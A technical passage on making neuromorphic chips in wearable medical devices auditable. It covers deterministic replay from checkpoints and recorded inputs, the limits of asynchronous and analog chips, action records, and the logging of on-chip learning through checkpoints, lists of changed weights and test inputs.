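Replay regenerates spikes that the log left out, by running the same network again on the recorded inputs from a checkpoint, a stored copy of the weights and neuron states. It works on any deterministic chip, meaning one that never varies its response to the same state and inputs. Each step then depends only on the one before:

next state = F(current state, inputs in this step, weights and settings)

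The hardware fixes F, the rule that computes each state from the previous state and the input. If the first state is correct and no input is missing, every later state through the end of the recording is also correct.

Replay saves energy when a network has far fewer inputs than internal spikes. In the example device, storing 30 seconds of internal spikes would take 122 millijoules even with Rice coding, while storing the inputs for the same period takes 12 millijoules. But the input record has to be complete, while a spike record with a few gaps is still useful.

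### What the record has to contain

| Item | Size in the example device | When to save it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, firmware version and network version | about 100 bits | at each start |
| Weights | 800,000 bits, or a 256-bit hash if the maker keeps a copy | once, if the chip doesn't learn |
| Neuron states | 32,000 bits | at the start of the recording |
| Input events, in order | 10 bits each | all the time |
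| State of each random number generator | perhaps 32 bits | with the neuron states |
| Dropped events | 10 bits each | when they occur |
| Changes of settings | 64 bits each | when they occur |

On many chips, a neuron's state includes a decaying input current as well as a membrane potential, which is why the table allows two 16-bit numbers per neuron. Some chips delay spikes on purpose, so a checkpoint must also include the spikes that have not yet reached their targets. In the fruit-fly network that Wang and colleagues ran on Loihi 2, every spike took 18 timesteps to arrive.

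The length of a timestep is an easy setting to forget. Wang and colleagues ran the fly network with steps of 0.1 milliseconds and again with steps of 1 millisecond. With the longer steps, they had to round both the 1.8-millisecond delay and the neurons' 2.2-millisecond rest after a spike to 2 milliseconds, which slightly changed the network.

Some chips use random numbers, for example to vary a neuron's leak. The numbers usually come from a circuit that produces a fixed sequence from a starting value, called a seed. The seed is enough to reproduce these numbers in a replay that begins when the chip started. For a replay that begins three months later, the investigator needs the generator's value at that point, or would have to step through three months of random numbers first.

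### How one missing item changes the result

The neuron from the first section had a threshold of 10, a leak of 1, and inputs A (+4), B (+5) and C (−3). It started at 0. Over five steps it received A, nothing, B, C, and then A and B together, and it fired at step 5. The table shows what a replay produces when one item in the record is missing or wrong.

| Error in the record | Result of the replay |
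|---|---|
| none | spike at step 5 |
| first spike from A missing | no spike; the potential ends at 9 |
| starting potential of 5 missing, so the replay starts at 0 | spike at step 5; the real neuron fired at step 3 |
| B's weight recorded as 4 | no spike; the potential ends at 9 |
| leak recorded as 2 | no spike; the potential ends at 9 |
| threshold recorded as 12 | no spike; the potential ends at 11 |

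A single error can also cause a second one. If A's first spike is missing, the potential ends at 9 instead of 1. If A spikes again two steps later, the neuron in the replay reaches 11 and fires, while the real one reached only 4. The replay has now lost one spike and gained another, and both errors pass to every neuron downstream.

A dropped event causes the opposite mismatch. If the chip dropped A's first spike but the input record includes it, the neuron fires in the replay although it stayed silent in the original run.

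### The input buffer in the example device

The log can store each of the example device's 800 input events a second in ten bits, with four for the channel and six for the number of timesteps since the previous event. With 1-millisecond timesteps, six bits cover gaps of up to 63 milliseconds, and the average gap is 1.25 milliseconds. The designer can reserve two of the 64 six-bit values, one to mark a longer gap and one to mark that the network dropped the previous event.

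The stream comes to 8,000 bits a second. Exporting it continuously would take 400 microwatts, eight times the audit allowance. Even if it were compressed to the theoretical limit of about 4,600 bits a second, exporting it would take more than four times the allowance. The uncompressed 8,000 bits a second would fit only if each bit took about 6 nanojoules, the figure for full-page writes to NAND flash excluding the processor's energy, and that would leave almost nothing for the rest of the log.

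A ring buffer in on-chip memory avoids most of the cost. Thirty seconds of inputs take up 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes. Writing them to the buffer uses roughly 8 nanowatts, and exporting the buffer after an alarm uses 12 millijoules, as much as the whole allowance provides in four minutes. (The section on saving and protecting the record discusses which events should trigger an export.)

The buffer has to hold the events that entered the first layer. This can conflict with the recommendation in the section on taps to record as close to the sensor as possible, before any preprocessing. If the preprocessing is digital and its settings are on record, the early tap is enough, because an investigator can repeat the preprocessing. Xylo's audio front end is analog. Bos and Muir describe an amplifier and 16 filters that process the microphone's signal, and a small neuron circuit for each filter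 that turns the result into events. Nobody could regenerate exactly the same events from a sound recording, so a log for Xylo should store the events themselves, which come in 16 channels, like those of the example device.

### Starting from the right state

The start of a ring buffer keeps moving forward, so the device can't save the neuron states just once. It can copy them every 10 seconds and keep the last three copies, which take up 12 kilobytes. When an alarm occurs, the oldest copy still covered by the input buffer is between 20 and 30 seconds old. The device exports that copy with the inputs, which uses another 1.6 millijoules. Together the inputs and states take up 42 of the 100 kilobytes of on-chip memory. The rest could hold almost six seconds of actual spikes, which the investigator could compare with the replay.

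Some chips may have no way to copy all their states at the same moment. The investigator then has to start the replay from a guess, such as zero, and run it until the network has forgotten the difference. If a state decays with time constant τ, the time this takes is roughly:

forgetting time = τ × ln(largest possible difference)

For a 16-bit number, the logarithm is about 11. The starting value of a membrane potential with a time constant of 20 milliseconds therefore stops having an effect after about 0.2 seconds. The longest time constant in Bos and Muir's keyword network is 2.56 seconds, which gives 28 seconds, almost the whole buffer. In the worst case it takes longer, because the error in a layer can't start to decay until the layer before it sends the right spikes. Adding up the longest time constants in all six hidden layers gives about a minute. Most starting errors would be much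 smaller than the largest possible one, so a test on real recordings would probably give a shorter time.

Rounding can stop a neuron's potential from decaying. Suppose a potential of 15 should lose one twentieth of its value in each step. The first loss would be 0.75. A chip that rounds this down to 0 leaves the potential at 15 forever, while one that rounds it up to 1 brings the potential to 0 in 15 steps. According to *Brian2Loihi* (Michaelis, Lehr and colleagues, 2021), Intel's first Loihi chip rounds up.

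In a network without a leak, the effect of the starting state does not fade over time. It may not fade in a network with feedback either, because a small starting error can grow as it circulates. For these networks, the device has to save the states or reset all neurons at known times, such as after each decision. The device only has to log the time of a reset, since every state is then zero. But a reset also erases what the network had stored about earlier inputs, so the designer has to train and test the network with the resets in place.

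### Chips with timesteps

Replay is easiest on digital chips with timesteps, because the order in which spikes arrive within a step usually makes no difference. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes how IBM's TrueNorth, one such chip, keeps spikes in the right step. A clock ticks 1,000 times a second, and new spikes wait in a buffer until their scheduled tick, so a spike that takes slightly longer to cross the chip still takes effect on time.

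IBM wrote the Compass simulator while its TrueNorth chip was still in development. Preissl and colleagues designed the two to correspond one to one, so they avoided analog neurons and chose random number generators with seeds that the user can set. After the chip was finished, Modha wrote in *TrueNorth's neurons to revolutionize system architecture* that chip and simulator were equivalent down to the spikes, which had let his team develop applications before the first chips arrived. *TrueNorth*, a paper on the chip's design, also describes a one-to-one correspondence between hardware and software.

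These statements come from the chip's makers, but a separate implementation gives them some support. *FPGA Based Emulation Environment for Neuromorphic Architectures* (2020) describes a copy of this type of architecture on a reconfigurable chip. Its developers used it to multiply 100 random matrices by random vectors, a task that runs for hundreds of ticks, and the results matched those from Compass in every case. The test compared two imitations of TrueNorth rather than the chip itself, but it suggests that the architecture's rules are precise enough for someone else to rebuild it.

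The most detailed test was done on Loihi. Michaelis and colleagues wrote an emulator, a program that imitates the chip's arithmetic exactly, and compared it with the hardware on a network of 400 excitatory and 100 inhibitory neurons with random background input. Every spike, potential and input current matched for 100,000 timesteps. The neurons were connected in loops, which made the activity chaotic, so a rounding error in one neuron would soon have changed the spikes of many others. An exact match on such a network is much stronger evidence that the emulator is accurate than a match on a quiet network, where small errors die out.

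The emulator works with whole numbers and updates each neuron in two stages:

current = old current − (old current / τ₁) + weights of the arriving spikes

potential = old potential − (old potential / τ₂) + current

The chip rounds each of the two losses up to a whole number and sets the potential to zero after a spike. Michaelis and colleagues also had to copy the chip's method of shortening weights and change the order of updates in their simulation program. A log therefore has to identify the chip and firmware versions, because if any of these rules changed, the simulation would no longer match the chip.

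One difference remained between the chip and the emulator. After a spike, a Loihi neuron rests for a set number of steps, and the chip counts those steps in the memory that normally holds the neuron's potential. The emulator holds the potential at zero instead. This has no effect on the spikes, but a checkpoint from the chip would contain a counter in place of a potential for every resting neuron. An investigator who loaded that checkpoint into the emulator without converting the counters would start the replay from the wrong state.

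An exact replay requires the chip's own arithmetic, so a general-purpose simulator is not enough. *Mapping and Validating a Point Neuron Model on Intel's Neuromorphic Hardware Loihi* compares Loihi with conventional neuron simulations and reports a high degree of precision. That is good enough for neuroscience, but not for an investigator who needs to know whether a potential reached 10 or stopped at 9.

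Numbers with decimal points add another source of error, because their rounding depends on the order of addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, while 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 gives 101. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) describes this effect in simulators of a piece of brain cortex, where the order of addition depended on how the program moved spikes. The double-precision versions, which keep about 16 digits, still matched the established simulator NEST spike for spike. Whole numbers give the same total in any order, unless a sum exceeds the largest value the chip can store and the chip caps it there.

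Xylo's design suits exact replay because it is a digital chip with a common clock and whole-number states. However, no one seems to have published a spike-for-spike comparison of Xylo with its simulator. Bos and Muir report their network's accuracy on the chip, which is a weaker test because two runs can give the same answer with different spikes. A maker who wants to rely on replay should run the comparison before selling the device. An investigator could also replay the recorded inputs on a second chip instead of the simulator, since the Xylo development kit accepts events from a PC. Comparing two chips wouldn't reveal a design fault that both share, but it would distinguish a damaged chip from a badly trained network.

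### Asynchronous chips

On an asynchronous chip such as Speck, the speed of each circuit can affect the result. But in a simple chain of layers without a leak, where each layer takes its events from one queue in order of arrival, the second layer receives the same sequence however fast the first one works. The spikes come out at slightly different times but are otherwise identical, so a replay of such a network needs only the order of the inputs.

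The order of arrival becomes uncertain where two layers feed a third. The neuron at 3 in the first section's example fires if A, B and C arrive in that order but not if C comes first. If A and B come from one layer and C from another, a delay of less than a microsecond in one layer could determine whether the neuron fires. Such delays depend on temperature, supply voltage and how busy each layer is, and no input record contains them.

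A leak causes a similar problem, because its tick reaches all the layers while some events are still passing through them. An event takes 3.36 microseconds to cross Speck's nine layers, so with a tick every millisecond, about one event in 300 is in transit when a tick comes. At the example device's 800 events a second, two or three events each second could fall on either side of a tick in a replay. The input record can at least preserve the order of events and ticks at the input if its six-bit gap field counts leak ticks instead of milliseconds.

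Speck's simulator, which its makers describe in Sinabs' *Specksim*, reproduces only part of this behavior. The chip passes each event through all the layers as it arrives, whereas the simulator processes all the events in one layer before starting the next. The makers expect only a small difference for networks trained to use spike rates, but give no measurements. The simulator accepts only layers in a single chain, and it has no leak and no biases (constant inputs to a neuron). It gives each output event the time of the input event that caused it, because the real times depend on the load on the chip, so a replay can't show how late a decision came. The investigator also has to convert the network to the chip's low-precision weights first, or the simulator will run the higher-precision version from the engineer's computer.

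Lost events are harder to handle, because even a count of Speck's losses would not show which events were lost. If the example device lost three of its 800 input events in one second, those three could be any of 85 million combinations. An investigator can't test them all, but could run a thousand replays, leaving out three random events each time. If every replay ends in the same decision, the losses probably didn't matter. If the decision changes in a third of them, the investigator can't establish from the log why the device acted as it did. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the test should leave out events from the busiest moments.

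A designer who wants exact replay on a milliwatt spiking chip should choose a simple chain network, avoid neuron leak if the task allows it, and keep the event rate below the level where layers start to drop events. The designer can then play the same inputs into several chips at different temperatures and check that they all send the same spikes.

### Analog chips

Exact replay is impossible on chips with analog neurons, for three physical reasons that call for different remedies.

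Manufacturing leaves slight differences, called mismatch, between transistors of the same design. In the low-power circuits these chips use, current depends exponentially on voltage, so by a textbook estimate, a difference of 5 millivolts changes the current by 10 to 20%. The mismatch is largely fixed, so the investigator should replay the inputs on the chip from the incident, not on another of the same model. If the accident destroyed the chip, only calibration data from before the accident can partly make up for the loss.

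Temperature changes the same currents. A chip might run at 33°C on the skin and 23°C on a laboratory bench, so the log should record the temperature, and the investigator should heat the chip to match. Noise, the random movement of charge in every circuit, differs in each run, and the investigator can account for it only by repeating the run many times.

The device also can't save the network's starting state, because that would mean saving thousands of analog potentials at once. The input record therefore has to begin early enough for the starting state's effect on the network to fade.

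The result is a statistical replay, which gives the probability of a decision. Suppose the example device had analog neurons and failed to send a command. An investigator plays the 30-second record into the chip 200 times, which takes 100 minutes. If the chip detects the pattern in 188 runs, it normally handles these inputs correctly, and the failure was either a chance miss, which happens in about 6% of runs, or the result of something outside the record. If it detects the pattern in only two runs, the miss was the expected outcome, and the fault is in the network or its settings.

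If the device had sent a command that none of the 200 runs repeats, the investigator could conclude with 95% confidence that the chip sends it in fewer than 1.5% of runs under these conditions. That would be a reason to look for damage, a wrong setting or an altered log. But a statistical replay can't show whether a particular neuron fired at a particular moment in the original run. If that matters, the device has to record the neuron's spikes during that run.

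### Do spiking chips resist auditing?

Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic systems are "harder to freeze, replicate, or inspect" than the systems that regulators had in mind. Their main reasons are that the weights keep changing while the system runs and that tiny differences between weights can alter the behavior of a whole network. They conclude that these systems are hard to audit by any of the usual methods: testing from outside, inspecting the weights and activity, and reviewing development documents.

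A run can be replayed exactly even in a network that amplifies tiny differences, as long as the replay introduces none. The Loihi test used a chaotic network, in which a microscopic error spreads, and the emulator still matched every spike. Tiny differences would be a problem if an auditor could obtain the weights only approximately, as on an analog chip.

Changing weights are a real difficulty, but many milliwatt products don't have them. Xylo's keyword network and Speck's digit network both run with fixed weights that engineers trained on ordinary computers. Kashif and colleagues cite the original paper on Loihi for their claim that weight updates on a chip are difficult to record, freeze or reproduce. Yet Michaelis and colleagues found that Loihi gives the same results, including the random rounding of its weights, whenever it runs the same configuration again. Their emulator could not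 reproduce the rounding, because Intel has not disclosed how the random number generator works. That obstacle comes from secrecy, and a regulator could remove it by requiring the maker to disclose the method. (The next section deals with replay on chips that learn.)

| Kind of chip | Freeze | Replicate | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital with timesteps, fixed weights | yes | yes, exactly; shown for Loihi | yes, by replay |
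| Digital with timesteps, learning | yes, with a checkpoint of the weights | on the same type of chip | yes, but changes need their own record |
| Asynchronous digital, fixed weights | yes | exactly for simple chains, at least in theory; otherwise approximately | mostly, if few events go missing |
| Analog | settings yes, physical state no | only statistically | only the signals that the chip can measure |

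The claim is therefore wrong for the first kind of chip and largely right for analog chips. For the others, it depends on the design. Kashif and colleagues similarly want regulators to classify architectures by whether their weights are static, change through continuous learning, or depend on analog states. It would help if the classification also covered whether the maker has published an emulator and shown that it matches the chip, because without one even a fully deterministic chip is hard for an outsider to audit.

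### The action record

Replay reproduces what the network did but not what the device did afterwards, so the action record has to cover the steps from the network's output to the effect on the wearer. In the example device, the record consists of two kinds of entry, each 64 bits long.

| Decision entry, every second | Bits | Action entry, for each command or override | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| serial number | 16 | serial number of the decision | 16 |
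| time, in milliseconds | 24 | time, in milliseconds | 24 |
| leading output | 4 | command | 8 |
| its score | 8 | measured effect | 8 |
| second output | 4 | who or what intervened | 8 |
| its score | 8 | | |

The decision entries use the 3.2 microwatts already budgeted. Even 500 action entries a day would add about 0.02 microwatts on average. The 24-bit time restarts every 4 hours and 40 minutes, so the log also needs a full date and time every hour or so. Both kinds of entry should use the same clock as the input record, or the investigator won't be able to match an action to the inputs that led to it.

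The scores show how close a decision was. In a spiking network, they are usually the spike counts of the output neurons. If "pattern" had 41 spikes and "no pattern" had 43, a slightly different signal might have changed the outcome, whereas 5 against 80 suggests that the network detected nothing like the pattern. Speck's 21-bit readout value can hold only one average, so a full entry would need the spikes of the output layer. Xylo's keyword network has only one output neuron and so no competing score. Its log could instead store the neuron's highest membrane potential in each second. Bos and Muir trained the network on that potential and varied the neuron's threshold to measure detections and false alarms at each setting. An investigator could use the recorded peak to work out whether a lower threshold would have detected a missed word.

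The value in the log's "measured effect" field has to come from a sensor. If the device only copies the command into that field, a broken wire will look like a successful stimulation. For an electrical stimulator, the device could measure the current through the electrode. A motor would need a position sensor, and an alarm would need a microphone or at least a current reading from the loudspeaker.

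The last field records whether a person or a safety circuit changed the outcome. The wearer may have pressed a stop button, a clinician may have switched off stimulation for an examination, or a low battery may have blocked it. The device should write an action entry in each of these cases, even when no command follows, because a blocked command would otherwise look the same as a missing one.

| Decision | Command | Measured current | Intervention | Likely explanation |
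|---|---|---|---|---|
| pattern | sent | normal | none | the device worked as designed |
| pattern | sent | none | none | broken electrode or stimulator |
| pattern | blocked | none | wearer | the wearer stopped it |
| no pattern, close scores | none | none | none | the network narrowly missed the pattern |
| no pattern | none | normal | none | stimulator fault, or another device controls it |

The action record also helps to explain the inputs. Stimulation changes the wearer's signals, and the electrodes may pick up the pulse itself, so the device may have caused a burst of input events that comes straight after a command. This limits what replay can establish, because the recorded inputs contain the effects of what the device actually did. If an investigator replays them through a corrected network that sends its command two seconds earlier, the recorded signals won't change in response.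 The replay can show that the corrected network would have detected the pattern sooner, but working out what would then have happened to the wearer requires a model of the body.

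## Recording what the chip has learned

A chip with on-chip learning stops running the approved network the first time it changes a weight. The hash logged at start-up then no longer matches the chip's weights, and a replay with the approved weights would test the wrong network. Two devices from the same batch will differ after a week of use because each has learned from its own wearer.

A learning chip also keeps training on undocumented data, and Kashif and colleagues conclude that audit and certification "become obsolete". That goes too far for digital chips, because a device can copy its weights as often as its battery allows. But the device has to make the copy before the incident. Many digital chips keep their weights in memory that loses its contents without power, so when the battery runs out, the chip loses everything it has learned except what the device has saved to the log.

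### One learning rule, step by step

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a common learning rule for spiking networks. If an input spikes shortly before the neuron it feeds, the connection gets stronger, because the input may have helped to cause the spike. If the input spikes shortly afterwards, the connection gets weaker. The closer together the two spikes are, the larger the change. A simple version for a chip with timesteps is:

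input first, or in the same step: change = +2 × ½^gap

neuron first: change = −2 × ½^gap

The gap is the number of steps between the two spikes, and the chip rounds each change towards zero. The table applies the rule to the neuron from the first section, which has a threshold of 10 and fires at step 5. In this example, A spikes once more at step 6, and C's weight is fixed.

| Step | What happens | Weight of A | Weight of B |
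|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | A and B spike once each; the neuron is silent | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | A and B spike together; the neuron fires | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | A spikes one step after the neuron fired | 5 | 7 |

The spikes from steps 1 and 3 are too old to matter, since their changes of 0.125 and 0.5 round to zero. A and B together now add 12 instead of 9, which is enough to make a neuron at rest fire. After a single learning step, an investigator who tested the neuron with its approved weights would get the wrong answer.

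The learning rule is local, so each change to a connection depends only on the two neurons it joins. This keeps the circuit small, but changes happen all over the chip with no central program to list them.

### Low-power chips that learn

Most milliwatt chips on sale don't learn. Open Neuromorphic's *Neuromorphic Hardware Guide*, a community-maintained directory, marks Akida, ReckOn and ODIN as learning on the chip, but not Xylo, Speck or Innatera's Pulsar. The chips that learn differ in how much of the network can change.

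| Chip | Weights that can change | Format |
|---|---|---|
| ReckOn | all of them, about 135,000 | 8 bits |
| ODIN | all 65,536, or a chosen subset | 3 bits |
| Akida AKD1000 | last layer only | 1 bit |
| TEXEL | about 9,000 | analog, settling into one of two states |

*ReckOn* (Frenkel and Indiveri, 2022) describes a research chip with 256 neurons that feed back into one another. Starting from random weights, it can learn to recognise gestures or a keyword. Each weight change is the product of three numbers: the sending neuron's recent activity (its eligibility trace), the error at the output, and a factor that depends on the receiving neuron's potential. An 8-bit weight can't store a small fraction, so the chip applies changes at random, with a probability that depends on their size. For example, a change of 0.1 can have a one-in-ten chance of becoming a change of 1.

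ReckOn uses at most 46 microwatts while learning in real time, less than the example device's whole audit allowance. Copying its weights once at 50 nanojoules a bit would take 54 millijoules, as much energy as the chip uses in 20 minutes of learning. The chips are not for sale, according to Open Neuromorphic's *ReckOn* page, but the design is open and runs on small reconfigurable chips.

Akida restricts learning much more. Putra, Wickramasinghe and Shafique (2025), in *Enabling Efficient Processing of Spiking Neural Networks with On-Chip Learning*, taught an AKD1000 three new keywords, using 160 samples of each. Only the last layer could change, and its weights and inputs had to be one-bit. The chip drew about 41 milliwatts while learning, too much to count as a milliwatt device. BrainChip's smaller Akida Pico may have different learning functions, which a designer would need to check before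 planning the log.

ODIN is a research chip from the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium. Its documentation (UCLouvain, 2019) describes a learning rule that acts whenever an input spike arrives. The rule raises, lowers or keeps the weight depending on the receiving neuron's potential and a 3-bit measure of its recent spiking. An optional command also pushes every weight towards the nearer end of its range. Because this command can change weights without any spikes, a log must include each use of it to reproduce the learning.

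On the ODIN chip, one bit per connection can mark its weight as fixed, but a single setting overrides those bits and applies learning to every connection. The device can't read this setting back from the chip, so it has to log the value when it writes it.

### Full checkpoints

Suppose learning can change all 100,000 weights on the example device's chip. A full checkpoint then takes 800,000 bits and 40 millijoules. Saving one a day uses 0.46 microwatts, about 1% of the audit allowance, and saving one an hour uses 11 microwatts, or 22%. Over six months, daily checkpoints take up 18 megabytes and hourly ones about 440 megabytes.

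The weights alone are enough to rerun the chip's decisions, but not to continue its learning. *Heterogeneous SoC Integrating an Open-Source Recurrent SNN Accelerator for Neuromorphic Edge Computing* (2026), which builds ReckOn into a larger system, lists thresholds, leaks, membrane potentials and eligibility traces among the contents of the chip's memory. A checkpoint for replaying ReckOn's learning has to include them all. The traces take little space because ReckOn stores them per neuron rather than per connection. Frenkel and Indiveri report that the traces add 0.8% to the memory of the same design without learning.

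Copying the weights may also interrupt the device. On ODIN, the designer has to pause the network before reading its memory, and the serial link uses 40 clock cycles for every byte. At an assumed 1 megahertz, reading all the weights takes 1.3 seconds, and the device would miss its wearer's signals during that time. But the pause ensures that all the weights come from the same moment. If the chip kept learning during the copy, the checkpoint would combine old and new weights that the network never used together.

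### Lists of changed weights

If only a few weights have changed since the last checkpoint, the device can save just those. Each entry needs 25 bits, 17 for the address (enough for 131,072 weights) and 8 for the new value. A list of 500 changes takes 12,500 bits and 0.6 millijoules, 1/64 of what a full copy takes. The list becomes larger than the full copy once more than 32,000 weights, or 32%, have changed.

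A map with one bit per weight can replace the addresses. The map takes 100,000 bits no matter how many weights have changed, and the new values follow it in order.

| Weights changed | List with addresses | Map and new values | Full copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12,500 bits | 104,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
| 5,000 | 125,000 bits | 140,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
| 20,000 | 500,000 bits | 260,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
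| 50,000 | 1,250,000 bits | 500,000 bits | 800,000 bits |
| 90,000 | 2,250,000 bits | 820,000 bits | 800,000 bits |

The map becomes smaller than the list at about 5,900 changes and stays smaller than a full copy up to 87,500. For one-bit weights, the map is as large as a full copy.

These lists contain the net change since the last record, not every update in between. ReckOn can update its weights at every timestep. In one task, it skipped 78% of the updates because one of the factors used to calculate them was zero. If the example device skipped the same share with one-millisecond timesteps, it would still process 22 million updates a second. Even if only one in a thousand of those altered a weight, listing the ones that did would take 27 milliwatts.

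To find the net changes, the device needs something to compare the weights with. A second copy of the weights would fill all 100 kilobytes of its on-chip buffer memory. At the 14 nanojoules a bit given in the section on energy, reading the last copy back from flash takes 11 millijoules, more than a quarter of the energy of a full checkpoint. The least demanding solution is a circuit that sets a marker bit whenever a weight changes, which needs 12.5 kilobytes of memory.

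An investigator can't use a list of weight changes without the checkpoint it starts from, and if a list is missing, every later version of the network is in doubt. Saving a full copy of the weights each week limits how many versions a missing file can affect. A daily hash of all the weights lets the investigator confirm that the reconstructed network is the one that ran.

### Replaying the learning

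On a deterministic chip, an investigator can in principle recompute every weight change from a checkpoint and the recorded inputs. The input recording is the only one of the four records that shows what the chip learned from. If the wearer's detector stopped detecting a pattern after a week with a loose electrode, a checkpoint would show the altered weights but not the cause.

However, recording the inputs takes 8,000 bits a second. After 100 seconds the recording is as large as a full checkpoint, and an hour of recording uses 1.44 joules, as much as 36 checkpoints. Recording inputs makes sense only for short, deliberate lessons, such as when a wearer presses a button to teach the device a new gesture. The record then also needs the labels the device received, since a wrong label can affect what the network learns as much as a wrong signal can.

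Learning also makes errors in a replay last longer. A wrong membrane potential usually fades, but a wrong weight remains until something changes it, affecting which spikes occur and what the network learns next. On a chip with random updates like ReckOn's, a wrong starting value for the random number generator would have the same lasting effect.

| Record for one hour of learning | Energy | What it can establish |
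|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 40 mJ | every weight at one moment |
| List of 500 changed weights | 0.6 mJ | the same, if the earlier records are intact |
| Change statistics, 256 bits | 0.01 mJ | how much changed, and roughly where |
| Inputs for replay | 1,440 mJ | how and from what the chip learned |

### Knowing the weights at the moment of an incident

A daily checkpoint can be almost 24 hours old when an incident occurs. The simplest remedy would be for the device to collect examples during the day, learn from them while charging overnight, save a checkpoint, and then keep its weights fixed until the next night. One checkpoint would then give the exact weights for the whole day, and saving it would not drain the battery. The device would need memory to store the examples, and it would adapt a day late.

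A device that has to learn continuously can stop learning after an alarm and save its weights together with the ring buffer. But these are the weights at the end of the buffer, and a replay needs the weights from 20 to 30 seconds earlier. The device could keep the time, address and old value of each weight change in a second ring buffer, so the investigator could undo the changes one by one. At 500 changes an hour, there would be about four changes in 30 seconds. This works only if the chip reports each change as it happens.

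### The weight-change ratio

Kashif and colleagues propose a much smaller record:

weight-change ratio = weights modified in a window / all weights

If 500 of the example device's 100,000 weights change in an hour, the ratio is 0.5%. According to the proposal, a low, steady ratio indicates that the network is mostly frozen, while a sudden rise suggests adaptation, a change in the data or possible tampering. An operator could restrict any device whose ratio exceeds a limit without exporting its weights.

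The proposal depends on the claim that many neuromorphic chips can raise a one-bit flag whenever a learning rule updates a weight. Kashif and colleagues do not name a chip that does this, and published descriptions of learning chips provide little support for the claim.

ODIN comes closest, with a monitoring mode that reports each change in the weight of one chosen connection out of 65,536. If 0.5% of the weights changed every hour, monitoring a different connection each hour would detect a change about once every 200 hours on average. ODIN's neurons also have "up" and "down" flags, but these show that the conditions for a weight change are present, not that a weight has changed. Frenkel and Indiveri describe ReckOn's update circuit in detail and mention no flag for weight changes, and Putra and colleagues mention none for Akida. The University of Zurich (2022) has published ReckOn's hardware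 source code, so a designer could add a change counter to a new version. Other chips may already have such a counter, but a designer can't assume they do.

If the chip doesn't flag weight changes, the device has to compare two copies of the weights, which loses most of the energy saving. Even with flags, the designer has to decide whether to count flags or changed weights, because a single weight that rises and falls 250 times raises 500 flags. Using one marker bit per weight ensures that each changed weight is counted only once.

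It's better to divide the number of changed weights by the number that can change than by the total. If only 4,000 of 100,000 weights can learn, dividing by the total gives a ratio of just 4% even when all 4,000 have changed. The ratio also doesn't measure accumulated change. At 0.5% an hour, every weight could have changed after 200 hours without a single unusual reading. A second ratio, comparing the current weights with the approved ones, would detect this.

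### Two histories with the same ratio

Suppose five neurons in the example device's last layer signal the pattern. Each has 100 inputs with a weight of 50 and a threshold of 1,000. When the pattern appears, 30 of a neuron's inputs spike in the same step and add 1,500, so it fires.

In one device, 500 weights scattered over the network each change by 1, half of them up and half down. Even if the weights on all 30 active inputs of one output neuron fell by 1, those inputs would still add 1,470, and the neuron would fire. In a second device, all 500 weights leading to the five output neurons fall by 20. The 30 active inputs now add only 900, so the device no longer detects the pattern.

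| | Scattered changes | Changes to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-change ratio | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Sum of increases | 250 | 0 |
| Sum of decreases | 250 | 10,000 |
| Changes in the last layer | about 125 | 500 |
| Pattern detected | yes | no |

The size, direction and layer of the weight changes each distinguish these devices, but the ratio does not. For each of the four layers, the device could store a 16-bit count of changed weights and two 24-bit sums, one for increases and one for decreases. Storing these 256 bits takes 13 microjoules, which is negligible even if the device does it every hour.

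Better statistics still can't establish what the network does. Suppose 250 weights in the last layer rise by 20 and 250 fall by 20. The device behaves as before if those weights belong to inputs that never spike, but its decisions reverse if the changes swap the weights of the "pattern" and "no pattern" neurons. The count, the sums and the layer are the same in both cases. Even a small change can matter, since a neuron whose inputs add up to exactly its threshold stops spiking if one of them falls by 1.

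### Test inputs after learning

After each learning period, the device can measure the network's behavior directly by playing a fixed set of stored test signals into it and logging the decisions and scores. Learning has to be off during the test, or the chip will learn from the test. The device should also reset the neurons before each signal and restore their states afterwards.

Twenty test signals of one second each take up 20 kilobytes of flash. Running them takes 20 millijoules, reading them from flash takes about 2, and saving the results takes less than 0.1. The total is a little over half the energy of a full checkpoint. Since the device can't monitor its wearer during those 20 seconds, it should run the tests while charging if possible.

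In the example above, the scattered changes would not change clear test decisions, but the changes to the output would make every test with the pattern fail. Scores can give an earlier warning. If the "pattern" neurons' spike count falls from 60 to 45 over a month, something is going wrong even though every decision is still correct.

The test set should include the classes the device knew before it learned new ones. Otherwise, the log could record a perfect result for a device that had forgotten all the old classes. Putra and colleagues report 94.74% accuracy after teaching Akida its three new words, which corresponds to 18 correct out of 19 test samples. They give no accuracy for the 32 original words after this training, although they warn that networks can forget old classes when they learn new ones.

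Even if the network passes all twenty tests, an investigator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on less than 14% of similar inputs. With 100 tests, the limit is 3%. Neither limit applies to inputs unlike those in the test set, so the tests can supplement a checkpoint but not replace it. The device could save energy by writing an extra checkpoint only when a test score changes noticeably.

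### Analog and resistive weights

TEXEL, the analog research chip from the section on taps, avoids part of the problem by making each learned weight settle into a high or a low state. Greatorex and colleagues can read out all of these states after learning. A full checkpoint is about 9,000 bits and would take only 0.45 millijoules at the example device's energy per bit.

Those bits don't record an internal voltage that rises and falls with each learning step before the circuit pulls it back to one of the two states. Two connections can both read "high" when one is a few spikes away from becoming "low". In one measurement, activity briefly pushed a weight down before it returned to its high state, so a log that read it only before and after would show no change. Repeating the learning may also produce a different result. When Greatorex and colleagues fed a connection random spikes at various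 rates, the rates determined only the probability that it would end up high.

Memristors, components whose resistance depends on the signals they have received, can hold a weight without power. Greatorex and colleagues designed the TEXEL chip to use two memristors for each learned weight. They had not yet added the memristors, and they used simulation to test the circuit that reads them. The weight is high if the first memristor conducts better than the second, and low otherwise. The weight stays the same if both conductances drift by the same factor, but it can eventually flip without any learning if one drifts faster.

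Resistive weights with many levels are harder to log because every reading contains noise. Suppose repeated readings of an unchanged weight have a standard deviation of 2 units. If the device counts any difference of more than 6 between two readings as a change, 100,000 weights will produce about 3,400 false changes, far more than the 500 real ones in the earlier example. Raising the limit to 12 reduces the false changes to about two but also hides real changes as large as 10. Averaging 16 readings cuts the noise to a quarter but uses 16 times the reading energy.

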